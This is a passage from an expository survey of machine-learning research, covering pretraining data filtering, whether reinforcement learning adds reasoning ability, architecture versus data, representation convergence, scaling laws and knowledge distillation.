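O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas researchers have generally been able to undo other safeguards, applied after the main training, within several hundred steps. They also gave the models 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. So filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and use it.

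The result does not extend to all filtering. When other groups filtered toxic text out of training data, their models did not become reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. An attempt to go further by training on false biology also failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The models were small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test.

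### Rewarding right answers

A language model's first and longest training has prediction as its objective. The result is called a base model. Builders can then switch to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions to problems and receives a reward for good ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the checking. If $r(x,y)$ is 1 when the solution $y$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, training tries to raise

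$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

the average reward over problems and over the model's attempts. Each step makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model in this way from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. This changed little besides the objective, because the architecture stayed the same and the model itself generated all the new training text apart from the problems and their answers. Many researchers took DeepSeek's results to mean that reinforcement learning lets models develop new ways of reasoning, such as checking and revising their own work.

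Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, disputed this. They compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when $k=1$, while a large $k$ shows which problems a model can solve at all.

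Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@128 is $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92 percent. A trained model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 percent at every $k$.

Yue and colleagues found this reversal on every mathematics benchmark they tried. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them, usually when $k$ was in the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. When they ran reinforcement learning themselves, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. They compared six versions of the algorithm and found little difference between them. With each version, the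 trained model's single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had answered 25 of these, with at least one valid solution for 24. Programming tasks showed the same trend, and guessing almost never works there because a solution must pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is weaker because they checked only two problems.

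The paper concludes that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but adds no new reasoning abilities. However, a small model trained on R1's written solutions did go beyond its base model.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

How much this conclusion matters depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing at random will produce a correct proof if it gets enough attempts. They reply that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is a reasonable limit for research. But most users want one answer and often have no program to check it, so for them a model that is right once in a hundred attempts can't solve the problem.

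Another reason brief reinforcement learning might add little is that the model learns only from its own attempts. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries and gets eight tries per step, all eight fail more than 99 percent of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. This limit depends on the choice of problems, and a builder could start with easier ones and move to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such an ordering, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

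*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". This is closer to Yue and colleagues' view than it may seem. Suppose a solution depends on five decisions, and the base model gets each of them right 5 percent of the time. It will get all five right about once in 3.2 million attempts, so the problem would look unsolvable in any practical test. If training raises each chance to 90 percent, the model succeeds 59 percent of the time. The complete solution is then effectively new, even though the base model could sometimes make each decision correctly. Other researchers cited in the same paper similarly claim that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones, and some report that longer training expands what a model can solve.

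The evidence from 2025 comes from modestly sized models with fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues call for larger runs and for tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over many steps. Their experiments are good evidence that much of the early gain was in reliability, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. How much it can add may also depend on what the base model learned first, so *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies the stages of training together.

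On either view, the builders changed the reward rather than editing the network's circuits, and they measured the effect on its behavior. If Yue and colleagues are right, most of the ability came from the text used in the first stage of training, whereas if their critics are right, some of it came from the objective. Neither view fits Betker's claim that only the dataset matters, because the base model and the trained one behave very differently on a single attempt. He could reply that the model's own attempts are a kind of data, but the reward determines which of them training reinforces.

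### The part that stayed fixed

An experiment that changes only the data can show that the data matter, but it can't rule out an effect of the architecture, which it holds fixed. For example, the three networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels had similar numbers of weights, and all fitted the training images perfectly. On new images, however, Inception scored 85.75 percent and the fully connected network 52.39 percent.

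How much the data contributes to test accuracy also depends on the network. Replacing random labels with true ones raised Inception's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but the fully connected network's by only 42.

The same caution applies to the invented biographies. Rewording the facts let GPT-2 retrieve them after fine-tuning, but models like BERT, an older type of language model that reads text in both directions, still couldn't retrieve most of them. Architecture mattered less when Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, quite different designs all stored about 2 bits per weight. With 100 appearances, models built like Meta's LLaMA stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2, so frequent repetition can hide differences between architectures.

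## Experiments that change the architecture, the optimizer or the size

Researchers test what the architecture contributes by keeping the data fixed and changing the network. Betker claimed that large models trained on the same data converge to the same point, which could mean that they give the same answers, represent inputs the same way internally, or reach the same error. Two networks could agree in one of these respects and differ in the others.

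### Learning the same images in the same order

*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020) trained many networks from different random starts and calculated, for each image, the fraction of networks that classified it correctly after a given number of passes through the data. Unlike accuracy, these fractions show whether the networks get the same images right. For example, if three networks each classify two out of three images correctly, their accuracy is the same whichever images they miss. But the fractions are 1, 1 and 0 if they all miss the same image, and 2/3 for every image if each network misses a different one.

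Among 27 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the fraction that classified a given image correctly was close to 0 or 1 for most images throughout training. The networks had different weights but learned the images in nearly the same order. To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each image's fraction over training, which gives a high score to images that networks learn early. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and another convolutional network, DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet.

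Networks with a high correlation of this kind can still differ greatly in ability. At the end of training, AlexNet misclassified 45 percent of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 24 percent. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others.

The shared learning order seems to depend on both neural networks and natural data. When Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of convolutional networks. The shared order also disappeared when networks were trained on random labels or on some artificial datasets.

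### Comparing whole paths through training

A network's answers contain more information than whether they are right. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared the probabilities that networks assign to every possible label. They measured the distance between two networks $u$ and $v$ as

$$d(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ln\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)},$$

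where $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that $u$ gives to label $c$ for image $n$, and $N$ is the number of images. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical. With two labels, a network that gives them 90 and 10 percent is at a distance of 0.01 from one that gives them 80 and 20 percent, and 0.51 from one that gives them 10 and 90 percent.

Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimizer and other settings, and saved about 70 snapshots of each. A snapshot's predictions for the 50,000 training images have 450,000 dimensions, yet a three-dimensional map captured 76 percent of the structure in the distances between snapshots, by a standard measure.

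Networks were compared at points where they had made equal progress from complete ignorance to the correct labels, so a slow network and a fast one could count as following the same path. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but moved further along it with each step.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because almost all the networks ended up fitting the same training labels. The median training error was at most 1.5 percent for every architecture. On test images, the architectures differed much more:

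| Architecture | Weights (millions) | Median test error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 | 39.7 |
| Vision transformer | 9.5 | 32.7 |
| Small residual network | 0.3 | 17.6 |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.4 | 15.4 |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.6 | 11.7 |
| Large residual network | 43.9 | 9.6 |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine, without convolutional networks' built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. With 50,000 images, that assumption helped more than extra weights did. The fully connected network made more than twice as many errors as the small residual network, despite having over ten times as many weights. Networks with the same architecture also tended to make the same mistakes. This is strong evidence that the data don't determine a network's behaviour when the dataset is small, but Betker was writing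 about models trained on far more data.

### When internal representations align

A network turns each input into a list of activations, its representation, before it produces an answer. Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, asked why different architectures often learn similar representations. They considered two training inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with target outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, and split a network into a part that maps inputs to representations and a part that maps representations to outputs. They assumed that training can adjust both parts freely as long as they stay smooth. The resulting equations depend on the architecture only through two constants, which describe how fast each part learns.

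If the starting weights are small, the theory predicts that the distance $d$ between the two final representations satisfies

$$d^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;\lVert x_2-x_1\rVert\,\lVert y_2-y_1\rVert,$$

where $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the learning speeds of the first and second part. Two inputs with the same target end up with the same representation, however different they look. If the targets are four times as far apart, the representations are twice as far apart. The architecture affects only the ratio under the first square root, which stretches or shrinks every distance alike.

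With large starting weights, the final distance depends on the inputs and the random initialization but hardly on the labels. The builder's choice of starting weight size therefore affects how much the labels shape the representation.

After van Rossem and Saxe fitted the two constants, the theory matched the training of 20-layer networks with various connections and nonlinearities, each trained on two inputs. On a full set of handwritten digits, the match for one pair of digits was only qualitative. The theory plausibly explains why sufficiently flexible networks behave alike, but because it assumes this flexibility, it does not cover networks that are strongly constrained by their architecture or too small for their task.

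### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the bolder proposal that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar representations in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar representations in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models generally scored higher with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16, or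 fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and data. The models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of the weak models varied more. One proposed reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that a large network is more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Training's bias toward simple functions may narrow the choice further.

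Huh and colleagues can prove convergence in an idealized world. They consider a learner that compares observations that occur close together in time with pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the representations $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ of two observations satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is 1.39, whether the learner sees images or text. But the proof requires every image and every caption to contain all the information about the event behind it. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech.

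### What the similarity scores leave out

Whether representations converge depends on the measure, because each measure ignores something:

| Measure | What it compares | What can differ at a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each input | The distances, and the arrangement of inputs further away |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | The similarities between all pairs of inputs | The orientation and overall scale of the representation |
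| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The ranking of all pairs by distance | The distances, if their ranking stays the same |
| Spanning-tree overlap | The links in the shortest tree that connects all inputs | The lengths of the links, and most other distances |

A score can also be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA gives unrelated representations a higher score when they have more dimensions. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and recalculated the score. They then set a threshold that scores from shuffled captions exceed at most about 5 percent of the time, and used it as the new zero. If the raw score is 0.4 and the threshold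 is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.2.

This correction cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car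 for a language model. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1 percent of the collection as it grew.

Comparing models that take the same kind of input tests Betker's claim more closely, because their training data is more similar. Koepke and colleagues found much higher agreement between such models. Vision models from the same family reached about 0.95 on RSA, and two from different families reached about 0.82. When six language models used captions to rank the distances between images of the same category, their agreement was 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent as high as agreement between vision models. This fits the view that the kind of data matters a great deal, but these models didn't train on identical data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

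*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that convergence is only local. The study used spanning trees to compare the overall structure of representations and found that the trees of more capable models shared more links between inputs. The agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths, but this requirement could be very strict. At the setting the paper calls moderate, a shared link whose length differs by 10 percent between the two models counts for less than a thousandth of a perfect match. Two models could therefore fail the test even if their distances were fairly similar.

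In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies reached different conclusions because some used stricter criteria than others. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88 percent of the shared links in their data, so the spanning-tree score mostly repeats a local measure. They also found that correcting a maximum over layers can make the CKA trend disappear. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

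None of these measures has shown that different models have identical representations, and identical behaviour may not require them. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks could agree in function even when their representations didn't match. If so, builders can get the same ability with more than one encoding, and we can infer little about networks' representations from their agreement in behaviour.

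### The same computation, different architectures

People who build networks usually care more about which one performs better for the same amount of computation than about whether two networks are alike. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation, and the best one reached 90.4 percent accuracy. Many researchers had believed that vision transformers would do better once there was enough data. Mao and colleagues had found a large gap between these two kinds of architecture on CIFAR-10. The difference between the experiments suggests that data can make up for a weaker inductive bias,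 as Betker would expect.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of language model at a range of sizes. The architectures improved at different rates as they grew, and the best one at a small size was not always the best at a large size. Someone who compares architectures only at small sizes may therefore pick one that does worse than another at a large size.

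### Predicting error from size and data

For a single architecture, the effect of scale is regular enough to predict. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's error from its size, data and computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

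Here $L$ is the prediction error per token, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The first term, $E$, estimates the error that even a perfect model would make because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error added by having a finite network and finite data.

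For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 .$$

These are the figures for Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher. Training computation is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two models took about the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla did better on most tests with a quarter of the weights. Hoffmann and colleagues found this improvement by counting weights and tokens, without knowing how either model stored anything.

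The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed part of the original data from a figure and fitted the formula again. They got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. They argued that the original fit matched the data poorly and that its reported uncertainty was implausibly small. With their constants, before rounding, the predicted error for Chinchilla is 1.97. This is close to the original prediction, but the part attributed to finite data falls from 0.16 to about 0.08.

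The formula has no terms for the encoding, the architecture or the quality of the data. Architecture and data quality affect its constants, so a builder who changes either has to fit the formula again. The formula also predicts only average error, and two models with the same average error can have different abilities. For example, a state-space model, an alternative to a transformer, can match a transformer's average error but have trouble recalling details from earlier in a text.

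### Knowledge in the structure

The clearest evidence that an architecture can contribute knowledge comes from networks that learn from almost no data. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2018), in *Deep Image Prior*, repaired damaged photographs with a convolutional network that had never seen another photograph. They gave the network random weights $w$ and a fixed random input $z$. Then they used gradient descent to minimize

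$$\lVert f_w(z) - x_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $x_0$ is a single noisy picture and $f_w(z)$ is the network's output. If training continues long enough, the network reproduces the picture with all its noise. But it reproduces edges, surfaces and repeated textures first, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture than the one it trained on. Similar procedures can sharpen an image or fill in missing pixels.

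The network was not trained on a dataset of clean pictures, so its knowledge of what they look like must come from the architecture and the way gradient descent acts on it. This knowledge is very general, such as that nearby pixels tend to be similar and that patterns recur. The network can plausibly fill in a scratch on a wall, but it cannot recover a particular person's face where a large hole has removed it.

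Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for architectures that work without trained weights. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network with several values of that weight. A search program kept the architectures that did well on average and varied them by adding units and connections or changing nonlinearities. Some of the resulting networks could control a simulated walker or racing car. On handwritten digits, one network averaged 82 percent accuracy with a randomly chosen shared weight and about 92 percent with the best one. Training its weights individually raised accuracy to about 94 percent.

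These networks show that knowledge can be stored in the wiring instead of the weights. The knowledge still came from the digit labels or the simulation's rewards, which the search program used to choose the wiring, so in that sense the search was another kind of training. In *Deep Image Prior*, by contrast, people had already designed the convolutional architecture using what they knew about images.

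### How far the strong claim survives

Betker's claim is right in an ideal case. A language model's average error is lowest only when its probabilities exactly match those of the text, so two models that reached this minimum would make the same predictions on text like their training data, whatever their architectures. By the two fits above, Chinchilla is still about 0.25 or 0.16 above the minimum, so another model with the same error could make different predictions. Even models at the minimum can disagree on text unlike the training data. In the small model with two training examples, the differences on such inputs came entirely from the third weight.

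Betker's claim is false for the small datasets that Mao and colleagues used, because networks that fitted the same images had test errors from about 10 to 40 percent. It is roughly right about overall accuracy for well-designed networks with a great deal of data, such as those of Smith and colleagues. It remains unproven for the details of behaviour, and the studies of representations do not support extending it to the encoding.

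## Training one model on another's outputs

If networks with different encodings can have similar abilities, an ability may be transferable from one network to another through behaviour alone. Distillation does this by recording a trained network's outputs on many inputs and training a second network to produce similar ones. The second network, called the student, usually has fewer weights than the first, called the teacher, and may have a different architecture, so copying the teacher's weights into it is often impossible.

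Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method distillation and gave it its standard form. They suspected that other researchers had neglected it because identifying a network's knowledge with its weights makes it hard to see how that knowledge could be transferred to a different architecture. Hinton and colleagues preferred to think of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a student network can store differently from its teacher.

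### Learning from probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose three answers have scores of 5, 2 and 0. At $T=1$, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 percent. At $T=4$, the exponentials are 3.49, 1.65 and 1, so the probabilities are 56.9, 26.9 and 16.3 percent. The higher temperature keeps the answers in the same order but gives the wrong ones enough probability to affect training.

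The probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers are useful because they show which things it treats as similar, which an ordinary label does not. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake the car for a carrot.

Distillation in its basic form has four steps:

1. Train the teacher in the usual way.
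2. Run it at a high temperature on a set of inputs, which need no labels, and record its probabilities $p_i$.
3. Train the student at the same temperature to lower $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, which is smallest when its probabilities match the teacher's.
4. Set the student's temperature back to 1.

If the correct labels are available, it helps to add a smaller term that rewards the student for predicting them.

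The gradient of the error with respect to the student's score $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. Training on an ordinary label would lower the scores of both wrong answers equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities at $T=4$ lowers the third answer's score about 2.6 times as much as the second's, so the student learns from a single example that the third answer is a worse mistake than the second.

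Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their teacher, with two layers of 1,200 hidden units, made 67 errors on the test images. A network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation at a temperature of 20. The teacher was trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, which helped it generalize. The student's training images were not shifted, but it apparently gained much of the same benefit from the teacher's probabilities.

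### A digit the student never saw

In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 87 percent of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to its score for 3 was much too low. When the researchers raised this constant by 3.5, the student recognized 98.6 percent of the threes. They chose the value that worked best on the test images, so this figure slightly overstates the student's accuracy. But a single constant can't describe what a 3 looks like, so the student must have learned that before the adjustment.

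The student must have learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave for 3 when it saw other digits. Some 2s look a little like a 3, and the teacher gives them a slightly higher probability of being a 3. Over tens of thousands of images, these small differences add up to a fairly complete picture of a 3. Hinton and colleagues also trained a student on only 7s and 8s. After they lowered the constants for those two digits, the student correctly identified 86.8 percent of a test set containing all ten digits.

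The student could not have learned this from the images alone. The information was in the targets because the teacher that produced them had been trained on images of threes.

### Learning from text and from grades

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes one. A student can learn from these probabilities in the way just described, but only if its builder can obtain them. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only its text, so outsiders have black-box access and must distill from that text.

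The simplest way to train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. If the teacher samples each token from its own probabilities, the gradient averaged over many samples matches the gradient from training on the probabilities directly. But a single sample contains much less information than the probabilities. If three possible answers have scores (logits) of 5, 2 and 0, the teacher gives the third answer only about once in 157 samples on average.

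*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of fine-tuning on text. The student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own. An early mistake can lead it into situations its training never covered, where it makes more mistakes. The student is also trained only on good answers and never learns which of its own habits to avoid.

The teacher can judge the student's own attempts. If the builder has the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can score every token the student writes. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 5 percent and the teacher gives it 20 percent. The teacher's log probability is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, and because this difference is positive, training makes the token more likely. If the builder has only the teacher's text output, the teacher can grade a whole attempt instead.

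*SODA* describes a method that collects one set of answers from the student before training, pairs them with the teacher's answers, and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. Chen and colleagues compared it with a method in which a second network continually learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student for answers it mistakes for the teacher's. SODA did as well or better in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster.

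### Good students that disagree with their teachers

A student can become accurate by copying its teacher closely or by learning the task in its own way. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished the two in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by measuring accuracy separately from fidelity, the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer.

In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, a ResNet-56, so a perfect copy was possible. The task was to sort photographs into 100 categories. The two networks agreed on fewer than 80 percent of test images, even with the largest training set tried. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher. With more training data, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell.

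Copying matters more when the teacher is much better than the student would be on its own. Stanton and colleagues used the averaged predictions of five networks as such a teacher and tried many ways of varying the training images. The highest agreement between student and teacher was 86 percent. But students trained on a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much, so a good part of the agreement reflects that student and teacher are both good at the task.

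The cause was mostly a failure of optimization. Stanton and colleagues trained a smaller network to copy a teacher with the same architecture. It agreed with the teacher on only 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25 percent of the mixture or less, the student still ended up a poor copy, but at 37.5 percent it reached nearly perfect agreement. Courtois and colleagues had similarly found in their shape-filling experiment that gradient descent reached a known solution only when it started nearby.

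A student model can learn to copy its teacher on simple tasks. With enough examples, a small digit-recognition model agreed with its teacher on over 99 percent of test images. On harder tasks, however, a student's accuracy isn't good evidence that it has learned the teacher's function, let alone the teacher's encoding.

A language model trained on another's answers can also perform well without being a copy of its teacher. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, fine-tuned a Qwen student on its teacher's answers and used another model to judge which of two answers came from the teacher. By his measure, the judge was right about 66 percent of the time before distillation and 58 percent afterwards, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The remaining differences were clearest in style and format, in answers to reworded prompts, and in technical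 subjects.

### Style without ability

In 2023, many people expected free models to catch up with commercial ones by training on the commercial models' answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the commercial model in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

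Tests with known answers gave a very different result. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data from ChatGPT | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The student models learned ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often missed the errors in the students' answers.

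Gudibande and colleagues think broad imitation failed because ChatGPT had learned far more from its original training text than a small set of conversations could contain. Using a larger base model helped more than adding conversations. Yet the targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. So imitation can transfer knowledge that the teacher's outputs cover, but broad conversations cover most subjects thinly.

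*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives a further reason why models pick up style so easily. Ishmam and Marino had a teacher correct a small student model's failed attempts at tasks on websites, such as placing an order. Fine-tuning reduces the student's error on every token, and that error was largest where the teacher's wording was unfamiliar. The tokens for the corrected action accounted for only a few percent of the error. Ishmam and Marino therefore had the teacher write its corrections in the student's style, and gave more weight to reasoning that made the right action more likely. Students trained this way scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those trained by the comparison methods.

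### Worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1

Imitation had a much clearer success with reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 model writes out long solutions before it answers, and the company fine-tuned smaller models on its outputs. *RLKD* (2025) reports that the student with 7 billion weights was trained on 800,000 samples and scored 92 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 55 percent for its base model. On difficult four-choice science questions, the score rose from 29 to 48 percent.

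*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects DeepSeek's figures for student models of four sizes. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| Student | Training | AIME 2024 (percent) | MATH-500 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | R1's outputs | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| 7 billion | R1's outputs | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | R1's outputs | 69.7 | 93.9 |
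| 32 billion | R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| 32 billion | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 |

The models in the last two rows start from the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes from this comparison that distillation is economical and effective, but adds that surpassing the best existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

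The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the student. All four distilled models learned from the same teacher, but the largest scored more than twice as high on AIME as the smallest. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also varied the amount of data, fine-tuning students on s1K, a curated set of about a thousand worked solutions. At 32 billion weights, the student trained on s1K scored 87 percent on MATH, close to the 91 percent of DeepSeek's own student. At 1.5 billion weights, it scored 43 percent, against 82 percent for DeepSeek's. On AIME, even the largest student trained on s1K scored only 37 percent, against 83 percent for DeepSeek's.

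These comparisons are rough. The students began from different versions of Qwen2.5, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek's student with 32 billion weights scored 83 percent in this test but 72.6 percent in DeepSeek's own test.

Several differences could explain why models trained on R1's outputs improved so much when those trained on ChatGPT's didn't. The R1 data concentrated on reasoning, there was a great deal of it, and the base models were better. A worked solution also contains intermediate steps that the model can practise, whereas an answer to a factual question contains only that fact. The studies don't separate the effects of these differences, but all of the differences concern the data or the base model, which a developer can choose without access to R1's internals.

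### How much a teacher is worth

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what makes a good teacher. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, and the students learned from the teachers' probabilities. The student's prediction error turned out to depend on three quantities:

$$L_S = F(N_S, D_S, L_T),$$

where $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from, and $L_T$ is the teacher's own prediction error. The fitted formula for $F$ was accurate to about 1 percent. Teachers with different sizes and training lengths were interchangeable if their errors were the same.

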